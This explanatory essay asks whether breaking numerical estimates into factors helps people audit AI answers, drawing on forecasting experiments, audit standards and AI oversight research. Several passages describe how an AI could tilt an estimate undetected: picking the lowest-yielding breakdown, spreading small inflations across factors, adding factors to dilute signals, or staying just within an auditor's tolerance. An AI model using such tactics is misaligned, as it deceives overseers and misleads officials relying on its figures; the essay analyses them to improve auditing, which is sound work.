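# Does breaking a numerical estimate into factors make AI reasoning easier for people to audit?

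## Factors, direct estimates and what an audit has to find

A direct estimate gives an unknown quantity as one figure. A decomposed estimate computes that figure from several separately stated quantities or probabilities, called factors. Forecasters and decision analysts have long broken estimates into factors in the hope of improving them. In 1968, Howard Raiffa called this practice the spirit of decision analysis, as MacGregor and Armstrong recount in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). Now that people ask language models for estimates, factors might also help them catch a mistake, or a deliberate distortion, that they would miss in a single figure.

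Suppose an official in a city of 600,000 people asks an AI how many disposable coffee cups the city throws away in a year, and the AI answers "about 47 million". The official can hold this against a vague sense of what is plausible and can do little else with it. When the official asks for the working, the AI replies that half of the 600,000 residents buy takeaway coffee, that each buyer gets through three cups a week, and that a year has 52 weeks:

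600,000 × 0.5 × 3 × 52 = 46.8 million

The figure is the same as before, but the official now has two numbers that anyone can confirm (the population and the weeks) and two that look like guesses (the half and the three). This is a Fermi estimate, a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity, usually made by multiplying a few factors. Whether the extra numbers help the official catch an error is an empirical question.

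### How factors combine

The coffee-cup estimate is multiplicative. *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) gives another example, a sales forecast that multiplies market size by market share. An additive estimate sums its parts, as when a company forecasts sales for each region and adds up the results. MacGregor and Armstrong use "decomposition" only for multiplicative estimates. They call direct estimates "global", while other writers call them "holistic".

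Probabilities combine slightly differently, because each one after the first must assume that the earlier events happened. Suppose the city is considering a ban on disposable cups. The chance that a ban is in force next year is the chance that the council votes for it times the chance that it takes effect in time given that vote, perhaps 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) describes how to use such probabilities as weights. The forecaster estimates the quantity separately for each possible event and weights each estimate by the event's probability. If the estimates are 8 million cups with a ban and 48 million without one, the combined estimate for next year is 0.25 × 8 million + 0.75 × 48 million = 38 million.

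The form of a breakdown matters to an auditor because it determines how much an error in one factor changes the result. In a product, a factor that is twice its true value doubles the result. In a sum, the effect depends on the size of the part. If tourists account for 3 million of 50 million cups, doubling the number of tourists adds only 6%. In a weighted average, the effect of a wrong probability is proportional to the difference between the cases. Raising the chance of a ban from 0.25 to 0.35 lowers the estimate by 4 million cups, but would barely change it if bans had little effect.

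### Accuracy, faithfulness, checkability and persuasiveness

An audit is a person's check of an estimate for errors or distortion when the true value is unknown. Not knowing the true value makes it easy to confuse four properties of an estimate.

Accuracy is how close the figure is to the true value. A common measure is the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. An estimate of 47 million has an error ratio of 2 if the true value is 23.5 million or 94 million.

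Faithfulness is whether the stated factors produced the figure. For example, the factors would be unfaithful if the AI recalled 47 million from an article about some other city and then picked factors that multiply to it. Checkability is whether a person can find what is wrong. Persuasiveness is whether the person feels able to judge the estimate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also from 2020, they add that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was right. Persuasiveness in an audit is a little broader than plausibility, because a person can also feel confident in rejecting a sound estimate.

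Any of the four can hold without the other three:

- Accuracy: the true number is 47 million, and the AI gives it as a bare figure to an official who distrusts it. There are no stated factors to be faithful or to check.
- Faithfulness: the AI really did multiply the factors it lists and got a wrong figure, but one factor is an index of consumer behaviour that the official can neither understand nor look up.
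- Checkability: the AI took a wrong figure from memory and attached factors afterwards, each with a reference to a public table. The official feels out of their depth, yet could open the tables and find the one that does not match.
- Persuasiveness: the AI worked backwards from a wrong figure to a few round, familiar-looking numbers on which nobody has data. The official comes away sure of having followed everything.

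Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a starker case, in which a system highlights the words that supposedly drove its decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when the decision is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the system when it highlights content words, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights don't show how the model decided. So better performance by users is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning.

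Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide a particular case only so far as it lets them verify the answer. On that argument, the official should care very little about faithfulness. Their example is a maze. Finding a path takes a long search, but if the AI draws one, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A decomposed estimate is only partly like this. The official can redo the multiplication in seconds, but "three cups a week" is itself an estimate, and tracing it leads to a survey or to another guess. If all the factors are right and the breakdown is complete, the figure is right no matter how the AI got there. But Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and leave model auditing aside. Faithfulness matters more when the official wants to know why the AI leans towards high numbers, or whether to trust its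 next estimate.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) formally defines checkability as completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a helpful system produces correct solutions and the checker accepts them. Soundness means that the checker rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a system of the same kind that is trying to fool it. Soundness is harder to achieve, because a format that exposes accidental mistakes may not expose mistakes chosen to get past the checker. The definition assumes school mathematics problems with one known answer. An estimate is right only to a degree, so an auditor must first decide how large an error is worth finding.

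Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use separate models for accuracy and checkability. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution so that weaker systems can check it, without changing the answer. Someone who checks the rewritten version is not reading the text that first led to the answer.

### Where a fault can sit

The most obvious place for an error is the value of a factor. For example, the AI might have written that buyers average three cups a week when they average one and a half. A list of factors seems best suited to exposing this kind of error, provided the auditor knows something about that factor.

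People can miss even enormous errors in arithmetic and units. If the AI takes three cups a week as three cups a day, the total rises to about 330 million. MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledge a similar error in a footnote. An earlier paper by Armstrong and colleagues gave the number of cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other papers cited the figure and nobody questioned it, though it comes to about 300 cards for every American.

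A missing factor is harder to notice because there is no line to question. The coffee-cup estimate has no factor for people who bring their own mugs. Leaving a factor out of a product has the same effect as setting it to 1, so the AI has in effect assumed that every takeaway coffee comes in a disposable cup, which raises the total. The estimate also omits commuters who live outside the city, which lowers it.

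An auditor who checks each factor separately can miss dependence between them. People break estimates into factors partly in the hope that some of the errors will cancel, but MacGregor and Armstrong warn that this fails when the errors go in the same direction. Suppose the share of buyers and the cups per buyer both come from a survey of downtown office workers, and both are 20% too high. The product is then 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. With probabilities, the usual mistake is to use an overall probability where a conditional one is needed. If the AI multiplies the 0.5 chance of a council vote by the overall chance of a ban, 0.25, it gets 0.125 and has counted the doubt about the vote twice.

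Finally, the breakdown itself may be a poor one. The AI could have started from the shops instead, with 500 shops each selling 200 takeaway cups a day, 350 days a year, which makes 35 million. Neither list looks strange, and an official who checks the residents, the buyers and the cups one at a time won't come across the estimate based on shops. MacGregor and Armstrong also require the parts of any breakdown to be easier to estimate than the whole, because otherwise breaking it down only adds error.

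Any of these faults can be an honest mistake or a tilt, which is a distortion in one or more factors that pushes the estimate in a chosen direction. Choosing the breakdown is an especially effective way to tilt an estimate. To get a low figure, an AI can try several breakdowns and present the one with the lowest result, and every factor in it can still be defensible.

### Why AI safety researchers took up the idea

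Forecasters used decomposition to get better numbers, while AI safety researchers turned to it because they expected people to lose the ability to judge AI systems' answers as wholes. People train AI systems by demonstrating a task or by judging the results, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that neither works when the task is "beyond human scale". In one of their examples, economic policy, an overseer could wait several years to see how the economy did, but a system learns very slowly from such feedback. A quicker substitute measure can reward the wrong behaviour, since a system that learns to maximise users' reported satisfaction may end up manipulating the users.

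Christiano and colleagues propose iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question into easier subquestions, copies of the AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with a stronger AI. The breakdown serves only to produce training material. Christiano and colleagues note that the finished system might solve the task in a totally different way, so it need not show an auditor any factors.

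Factored cognition means splitting a hard task into small pieces, each done or checked by someone who sees only that piece. Andreas Stuhlmüller of the nonprofit Ought described it in a 2018 talk, *Factored Cognition*. Each person works on one question for perhaps 15 minutes, can pass subquestions to other people, and knows nothing of the rest except what arrives in questions and answers, so nobody builds up a private understanding that the record leaves out. One of his examples is a Fermi estimate that combines upper and lower bounds for each component. The approach is attractive for safety because a bad result would have to come from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed, though Stuhlmüller called this far from a guarantee. In the coffee-cup estimate, for example, every step could pass while the total is wrong because of the missing mugs. In later notes on the talk, he described factored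 cognition as a research question about whether such splitting is possible, and conceded that examples like Fermi estimation make it look easier than it would be on problems far beyond the overseer. Ought later tried the idea on arguments about film reviews, and other researchers have since tested whether answering subquestions in separate contexts makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful.

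In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun turned the idea into a recommendation in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had no record of similar telescopes to go by. Long-range forecasters also lack a useful record, since outcomes arrive too late to train or correct them. Stuhlmüller and Byun therefore want people to supervise the reasoning steps, which also leaves the system no outcome measure to game. They admit that developers face pressure to do the opposite, because tuning all of a system's parts together for the final result can almost always improve it on a given measure. The parts then lose their separate meanings, so a number labeled "cups per buyer" might no longer be an estimate of cups per buyer.

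The overseer can audit reasoning without checking everything. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, an explanation of Christiano's proposals, compares the overseer to a tax auditor who questions a corporation about the details of its expenses. The overseer thoroughly examines a random selection of decisions and severely punishes any justification that looks subversive.

Most recent work on reading AI reasoning deals with the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) introduced it as a way to help models solve multi-step problems, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as standard practice. Safety researchers saw that it might also let people watch for bad intentions, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls a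 "new and fragile opportunity". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that it is fragile because new training methods could make the text unreadable and new model designs could move the reasoning out of words.

The factors an official sees may come from the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, or an explanation written for the user. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that each step away from the model's computation can lose information or add distortion, and that an explanation for users may be written for clarity or persuasion. They also distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from the reasoning what the model did or what influenced it, and argue that evidence for one does not by itself establish the other.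 Monitorability also differs from checkability, though both depend on the reader. In the test used in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), researchers change something that alters the model's answer, and a monitor has to detect the influence from the chain of thought alone. A monitor could pass by noticing that a cup manufacturer's remark had changed the coffee-cup figure, without being able to tell whether 47 million is right.

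## A worked estimate with one large error and several small ones

Suppose an official in a city of 1,000,000 people asks an AI how many bicycle repairs the city's shops do in a year. The AI multiplies the population by the number of bicycles per person, the share of bicycles that go to a shop during the year, and the number of repairs for each bicycle that goes:

1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 300,000

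The bicycle numbers are all invented. In this example, these four factors are correct and 300,000 is the true answer. The official can look up the population but has only a rough idea of the other three factors. How easily the official notices a fault depends on the fault and on what the official does with the list.

### Four faulty versions

In the simplest case, the AI misplaces a decimal point and writes 15 repairs per bicycle, which makes the total 3,000,000. Anyone who owns a bicycle knows that it doesn't go to the shop 15 times a year. A total of three million repairs in a big city is harder to reject on sight. The official might think of dividing it by the population, which gives three repairs per resident and looks like too many, but the official would then already be doing a small breakdown.

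Now suppose the AI makes each of the three uncertain factors 25% too high. It states 0.5 bicycles per person, a repaired share of 0.625 and 1.875 repairs per repaired bicycle, for a total of about 586,000. This is nearly double the true figure, since 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95, yet all three stated numbers are believable.

The AI may also leave something out, as it left out people's own mugs in the coffee-cup estimate. Suppose the city has 20,000 hire bicycles, and the operator sends each one to local shops ten times a year. That adds 200,000 repairs, raising the true total to 500,000, so the AI's estimate of 300,000 is 40% too low. Experiments with fault trees suggest that people often overlook a missing branch.

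Finally, two factors may again rest on one bad survey, this time one whose respondents were mostly members of cycling clubs. The repaired share and the repairs per bicycle are both 40% too high, at 0.7 and 2.1, so the total is 588,000. That is almost the same as when three factors are 25% too high, but here the official has only one mistake to find. If the AI names the survey, the official can discover both errors by asking who filled it in. Otherwise, the official may look for repair statistics, find the same survey, and conclude that both factors are sound.

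### How far a tilt stands out

Errors in a product are easier to compare on a log scale. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total error is the sum of the errors in the factors.

Suppose the official is uncertain about each of the three factors by a factor of 1.5. That is, the official is about 68% confident that the true value lies between the best guess divided by 1.5 and the best guess multiplied by 1.5. For bicycles per person, a best guess of 0.4 gives a range from 0.27 to 0.6. On the log scale, each factor's uncertainty is σ = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Without a breakdown, the official is uncertain about the total by a factor of 3, so anything from 100,000 to 900,000 seems reasonable. This direct uncertainty is σ_D = ln 3, or about 1.10.

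The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the usual rule for combining uncertainties, known as the law of propagation of uncertainty. When independent uncertain quantities are added, the square of the combined uncertainty is the sum of the squares of the separate ones. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, so n factors that each have uncertainty σ on the log scale have a combined uncertainty of σ√n. For the official's three best guesses, that is 0.70, or a factor of about 2. NIST also gives a version for products that uses relative uncertainties directly, but it relies on an approximation that works best when the uncertainties are small. A factor of 1.5 is not small, so the log scale is safer here.

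Let B be the total tilt, measured as the natural log of the ratio of the stated total to the true total. For the total of 586,000, B = ln 1.95, or about 0.67. The signal is the size of the tilt divided by the official's uncertainty about the quantity being checked. A signal of 1 is weak because the official's own errors would produce one at least that large about a third of the time even if the AI's estimate were perfect. They would produce a signal of at least 2 only about one time in twenty.

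| What the official checks | Signal | When the total is 1.95 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| The one factor that carries the whole tilt | B/σ | 1.65 |
| Any one of n factors that share the tilt equally | B/(nσ) | 0.55 |
| The stated total against a product of the official's own factors | B/(σ√n) | 0.95 |
| The stated total against a direct guess | B/σ_D | 0.61 |

A list of factors therefore helps most when the whole error is in one factor. If the AI had put the entire tilt into the repairs per bicycle, it would have had to write 2.9 instead of 1.5, and the official would have had a decent chance of objecting. The decimal slip is far larger, with a B of ln 10, or 2.30. Its signal is 5.7 in the factor, compared with 2.1 in a direct look at the total.

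When the three factors share the tilt, each has a weaker signal than the total alone. An official who asks whether each factor is reasonable is therefore making three checks that each reveal very little. With the same knowledge, the official could get a signal of 0.95 by writing down their own value for each factor, multiplying the values and comparing the result with the AI's total.

### Approving factors and rebuilding the estimate

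Suppose the official's own best guesses are 0.35 bicycles per person, a repaired share of 0.5 and 1.6 repairs per repaired bicycle. The AI's tilted factors are 1.43, 1.25 and 1.17 times as high. The official is uncertain about each factor by a factor of 1.5, so all three seem acceptable and the official approves the total of 586,000. But the official's own factors give a total of 280,000. The AI's total is 2.1 times that, slightly more than the factor of 2 by which the official's own total is uncertain. Comparing the totals therefore gives the official a mild reason for suspicion, which checking each factor separately did not.

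Approval is the weaker test because it reduces each comparison to a yes or a no. The official noticed, or could have noticed, that all three numbers were somewhat high, but that information is lost when each one gets a "yes". An AI that knows the official will accept anything up to 1.5 times the right value can state 0.6, 0.75 and 2.25 and reach a total of just over a million, which is 3.4 times too high. When the official rebuilds the estimate, the small disagreements accumulate. The official's own mistakes accumulate too, but they partly cancel because some are too high and others too low, while a tilt pushes in one direction.

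The methods also differ in how often they would catch the tilt. Suppose the official checks only for totals that are too high, and sets each method to raise a false alarm on one sound estimate in ten. The check on each factor must then have a lower false-alarm rate than the check on the total, because three factors give three chances of a false alarm. If the official's errors follow a normal distribution on the log scale, the chances of catching a total that is 1.95 times too high are as follows:

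| Where the tilt sits | Checking each factor | Rebuilding the estimate | Direct look at the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one factor | 47% | 37% | 25% |
| Equally in three factors | 28% | 37% | 25% |

An official with this much knowledge will miss most estimates that are nearly double the truth, whichever method they use. When the error is spread across three factors, checking each factor still works slightly better than judging the total directly, because the official has three chances to notice a problem. Rebuilding the estimate works equally well regardless of which factors contain the error, but it shows only that the total is too high, so the official must go back to the factors to find out why.

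Statisticians face a similar trade-off when they test many quantities at once. Giessing and Fan (2023), in *A Bootstrap Hypothesis Test for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors*, call it "statistical folklore" that tests based on a sum of squares are good at detecting many small deviations, while tests based on the largest deviation are good at detecting a few big ones. They show that this holds for their own family of tests. The parallel with an audit is loose, since these tests are meant for very large numbers of quantities, and squaring a deviation discards its direction. Rebuilding the total keeps the direction, so it is better at finding errors that lean the same way but can't detect errors that cancel. Someone who doesn't know in advance which pattern to expect can use both kinds of test, and *Rank-based Maxsum test for high dimensional regression coefficient* (2026) develops combinations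 for this purpose. The official could likewise look for any single outlandish factor and then rebuild the total.

Reviewers of medical research face this problem when they count how many studies found a statistically significant benefit. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, rejects this method in its guidance. A study too small to detect an important effect counts as showing no benefit, even if a larger study with an identical result counts as showing one. As more studies are added, the chance of detecting the effect by this method tends to zero, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate. The official makes a similar mistake by treating "I can't say this factor is wrong" as "this factor is right".

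Financial auditors have to choose between the same two methods. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for audits of companies listed in the United States, and its *AS 2501* covers accounting estimates, such as the value of an asset that nobody trades. Auditors may test the process the company used to reach its estimate, or develop an independent expectation from their own methods, data and assumptions and compare the two. They may also wait for later events to settle the matter, but that doesn't help an official who needs the figure now. If they test the company's process, they must judge its important assumptions "both individually and in combination", so approving each one separately is not enough.

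A related rule, PCAOB's *AS 2810*, covers the case where each estimate in a company's accounts is reasonable, but all of them differ from the best-supported figure in a way that raises earnings. The auditor should then consider whether management is biased. The pattern is the same as in the bicycle estimate with three factors 25% too high, except that the numbers here are separate entries in the accounts.

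In practice, auditors mostly seem to approve an estimate piece by piece. For *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to verify the details of management's estimate one element at a time and seldom analysed the estimate as a whole. The reported problems included failing to notice when an estimate was inconsistent with other company data or with outside conditions. Griffith and colleagues attribute the habit partly to standards and firm policies that emphasised verifying management's model, and partly to the way firms divide knowledge between auditors and specialists. The interviews don't show how many errors the auditors missed or whether rebuilding the estimates would have caught them. But they suggest that people who receive a list of factors will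 tend to check them one by one, even after years of professional practice.

Rebuilding the estimate from the AI's own list of factors won't reveal anything the list omits. If the AI left out hire bicycles and the official fills in the same four factors, the official will also get about 300,000 and find nothing wrong. A direct guess might include them, but its signal is only 0.46. The official would do better to start from the shops. If 250 shops each do 8 repairs a day on 250 days a year, the total is 500,000, which includes hire bicycles because the shops repair them too. If the official knows the number of working days and is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 about each of the other two numbers, the signal is 0.89, almost as strong as when the official rebuilds the tilted estimate.

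### When a direct look is better

Rebuilding the estimate from its factors is more accurate than judging the total directly when σ√n is smaller than σ_D. In the bicycle example it is smaller, because multiplying three guesses leaves the official uncertain by a factor of 2, while guessing the total leaves a factor of 3. But someone who runs a chain of repair shops might know the yearly total to within 20% and have no idea how many bicycles people keep at home, so the factors wouldn't help them check the estimate.

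MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008), a course's lecture notes, explains why breaking a very unfamiliar quantity into factors often improves the estimate. The lecturer would have put yearly US oil imports between a million and a trillion barrels before breaking them into factors. Afterwards, the lecturer would have been surprised by an error of more than a factor of 10 in either direction. The notes model this with a quantity of 10¹², which a person guesses as either 10⁸ or 10¹⁶. When the person splits it into 16 equal factors and guesses each one too high or too low at random, most of the errors cancel. In the notes' four random trials, two estimates are within a factor of 10 of the truth and two are off by a factor of about 30, compared with 10,000 for the single guess.

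However, the benefit in this model follows from its assumption that a person's uncertainty about a number grows in proportion to its exponent, which makes smaller factors easier to guess. The blog post *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021) drops that assumption and states that, in general, breaking up an estimate helps only if the squared uncertainties of the factors, on the log scale, add up to less than the squared uncertainty of the direct guess. The post also suggests a rough test, which its author calls speculative. The estimator writes down a number that seems too low and one that seems too high for the total and for each factor, then checks whether the factors' squared log gaps add up to less than the total's. For the population of Chile, the author's direct limits were 1 million and 100 million, which gives a squared gap of 4. The limits for the number of regions (5 and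 30) and for the people in each (500,000 and 5 million) gave squared gaps of 0.6 and 1, which add up to less than 4, so the breakdown was worth using.

Multiplying the number of regions by the people per region gave an estimate of 19 million for Chile's population, close to the true figure of about 18 million. But the middle value for the number of regions was about 12, when there are 16, and the value for people per region was about 1.6 million, when the actual number is a little over 1 million. An auditor who knew Chile's geography would have rejected both factors, even though the estimate was very good. Checking factors one at a time can therefore flag errors that cancel out, as well as miss errors that add up.

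With the official's uncertainties, rebuilding beats the direct look for up to seven uncertain factors and loses to it from eight onwards. An AI could therefore hide a tilt by adding factors. If nine uncertain factors share the tilt that three shared before, each needs to be only 7.7% too high. The signal falls to 0.18 in each factor and 0.55 in the rebuilt total, while the direct look stays at 0.61. If the AI instead makes all nine factors 25% too high, each error is as hard to spot as it was in the short list, but the total is 7.5 times the true value and the direct look has a signal of 1.8. So even an auditor with a full list of factors should check whether the total is believable. A longer list helps only if the auditor knows the added factors well.

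### When the official's errors go together

The advantage of rebuilding depends on the official's own errors being independent. An official who cycles to work every day may overestimate how many bicycles people own, how many of them go to a shop and how often. NIST's full rule has an extra term for such cases, the covariance, which measures how far two errors tend to move together. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the combined uncertainty is

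σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With no correlation this is σ√n, as before. With a correlation of 0.5, the signal from rebuilding the tilted bicycle estimate drops from 0.95 to 0.67. The direct look is better when the correlation is above about 0.72. If the errors move together completely, they no longer cancel, and the signal is 0.55, the same as the official would get from a single factor.

Correlation between errors can also help the official. An official who counts every rusty bicycle in a shed will overestimate the number of bicycles and will probably underestimate the share that go to a shop, since nobody repairs the rusty ones. The two errors offset each other in the product, so rebuilding is more reliable than σ√n suggests, even though each factor looks worse.

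The problem is more serious if the official tends to make the same errors as the AI. If both rely on the survey of cycling clubs, the official's factors contain the same mistake, and the rebuilt total agrees with the AI's. The official then becomes more confident in 588,000 without any added reason to be. A second AI that had learned its numbers from the survey would give the same false reassurance. The PCAOB guards against this in company audits by requiring auditors to test any company data or assumptions they use in their own estimate.

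The AI's numbers can influence the official even without a shared source. Suppose the official reads the AI's list first and then chooses values halfway, on the log scale, between the guess they would have made alone and the AI's. The rebuilt total will average about 420,000, so 586,000 will look 40% too high when it is 95% too high. The obvious remedy is for the official to write down their own values for the factors before seeing the AI's. An experiment with apartment prices has tested whether making one's own estimate first helps people notice a model's mistakes.

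## Experiments comparing direct and decomposed estimates

An official who rebuilds an AI's estimate relies on the claim that people get closer to the truth by estimating factors than by guessing the total. Researchers have tested this claim since the 1970s by asking people for quantities that hardly anyone knows but an almanac records, and comparing direct answers with answers built from factors. In nearly all of these experiments, participants made their own estimates, so the results concern accuracy. Participants judged someone else's figure in only one of the experiments described here.

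### The first tests

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 Wharton School students up to five questions each. In each class, about half the students answered directly, for instance by writing down how many packs of Polaroid colour film they thought Americans had used in 1970. For that question, the other half estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each owner used and the share of the film that was colour. Two of the researchers and another professor had written the breakdowns without knowing the true answers, so they couldn't pick factors that happened to give the right result.

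Armstrong and colleagues scored each answer by its error ratio and took the median for each group. The decomposed answers were worse in only one of 13 comparisons, with a median error ratio of 6.0 compared with 5.9 for the direct answers. The gains were largest on the hardest questions. Students already had a fair idea of how many families lived in the United States, and both methods gave error ratios between 1.2 and 1.4. For the pounds of tobacco the country produced, decomposition reduced the median error ratio from 103.2 to 2.1 in one set of classes, from 18.0 to 7.4 in another and from 9.0 to 5.7 in a third. Across all the classes, 64% of the direct tobacco answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

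In *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) varied how much help five groups got with 16 estimation questions, such as how many people US hospitals employ. One group received a complete breakdown with instructions for combining the parts, and another received the parts without the instructions. A third group listed their own components and estimated each one, a fourth only made the list, and a fifth had no help. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of structure, and people's answers also agreed more closely with one another.

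The researchers supplied the successful breakdowns in both studies. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students break down two questions themselves. These students did worse on both questions than 11 students given a ready-made breakdown, though the differences were not statistically significant. Someone who reads an AI's factors also gets a ready-made breakdown, but has no assurance that it was meant to be accurate.

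### Ten quantities estimated both ways

MacGregor and Armstrong first went back to these two studies to see which questions had benefited from decomposition. From the 1988 data they picked six questions with very large answers and wide disagreement among the estimators, and five with smaller answers and little disagreement. On the six, the typical error ratio was 99.3 for direct estimates and 3.0 for decomposed ones. On the five, it was 1.8 for direct estimates and 2.3 for decomposed ones, so decomposition made the estimates slightly worse. But the pattern needed a new test, because they had divided the questions after the results were known, and because wide disagreement means that many people must be far from the truth, which leaves more room to improve.

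For that test, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's student newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. Four of the quantities were small or moderate, and six were in the millions or billions. They randomly assigned people to estimate directly or work through factors. They measured accuracy with error ratios, where 1 is a perfect score, and averaged the ratios within each group using a geometric mean. This averages on the log scale, so one person who is wrong by a factor of a million doesn't dominate the result.

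| Quantity (for the United States, except wheat) | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
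| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.243 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition did better on five of the six large quantities and worse on three of the four others, but only five of the ten differences are statistically clear individually. Decomposition clearly helped with the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat, and clearly hurt with the Argentine immigrants. The coin was not one of the large quantities, so it doesn't fit the idea that decomposition helps only with huge numbers.

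MacGregor and Armstrong subtract the decomposed estimate's error ratio from the direct estimate's and call the difference the "error reduction". This is hard to interpret because very different improvements can have the same reduction. The ratio for athletic shoes fell by 4.10, from 19.95 to 15.85, which are both poor, but a fall from 5.10 to a perfect 1 would give the same reduction. The median reduction for the six large quantities is 19.78, which they describe as roughly a 20-fold improvement. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold. They use the same subtraction to report that decomposition raised the median error on the four smaller quantities by 458%, while division makes the median error about one and a half times as large.

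The error ratio of 1.86 reported for the decomposed car accident estimates is also too low to be quite right. According to the paper's figures on the spread of estimates, a quarter of them were 1.2 million or lower, which is at least 20 times too low. Even if all the others had been exactly right, the geometric mean of the error ratios would have been at least 2. Perhaps 1.86 is the error of the group's average estimate, in which high and low guesses cancel. Decomposition certainly improved the estimates a lot. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, all far too low, while the middle half of the decomposed ones ran from 1.2 million to 63 million, a range that includes the true figure.

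Decomposition mostly helped people avoid very large errors and did little for precision. Only 9.0% of the decomposed estimates were within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of the direct ones. Both groups were far too confident, but those who used factors were a little less so, giving their answers an average 32.6% chance of being within 10%, against 38.9% for those who answered directly. So working through factors did not make these people surer of their own estimates. The comparison did not test whether reading someone else's factors makes people surer.

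### Why some estimates got worse

MacGregor and Armstrong say decomposition works only if the total is hard to estimate, people's relative errors are smaller on the parts than on the total, and the errors in the parts are not strongly biased in the same direction.

The number of presidents was a poor candidate for decomposition. Most people know it roughly, and direct estimates had an error ratio of 1.23, which left almost no room for improvement. For familiar quantities of moderate size, people often already have a usable number, and a breakdown replaces it with several guesses, each of which can be wrong.

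Breaking down the estimate of Argentine immigrants made it much less accurate. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, a range that includes the true figure of 2,800. The breakdown required people to estimate the population of the United States, which is in the hundreds of millions, and the middle half of the results then ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. People disagreed about each part as much as they had disagreed about the total, so no part was easier to estimate, and the errors were not independent. MacGregor and Armstrong had assumed that participants would know the population, but the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.97. Looking it up would have removed a factor of about two from a typical participant's error, but the breakdown had made the average error nearly ten times larger.

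Whether decomposition helps seems to depend less on the size of the answer than on whether the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong compared the spread of people's estimates for the parts and for the total on six of the ten quantities. By this measure, the parts were easier for the coin, the wheat and the presidents. Decomposition improved the coin and wheat estimates and made little difference to the presidents. The parts were not easier for *TV Guide*, the bank failures and the immigrants, and decomposition did worse than direct estimation on all three. Six questions are too few to settle much, but the ease of the parts fits these results better than the size of the answer does, since decomposition improved estimates for the coin, a tiny quantity, but not for *TV Guide*'s circulation, which is in the millions.

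People can also test this condition without knowing the true value. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest trying an important question on about 20 people first and keeping the direct estimate if direct estimates vary less from person to person than estimates computed from factors. A later chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, gives much the same advice and also recommends breaking down one quantity in several ways and reconciling the results.

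In an audit, the parts have to be easier for the auditor, however good the AI's own data on them may be.

### 66.5 billion postcards

MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledge in their first footnote that 66.5 million contest cards was misprinted as 66.5 billion. The error concerned the hardest of the five questions from 1975, about a contest in which a radio station and a chewing gum company promised a free rock concert to the Philadelphia high school that sent in the most handwritten cards. Armstrong and his co-authors missed the error while proofreading.

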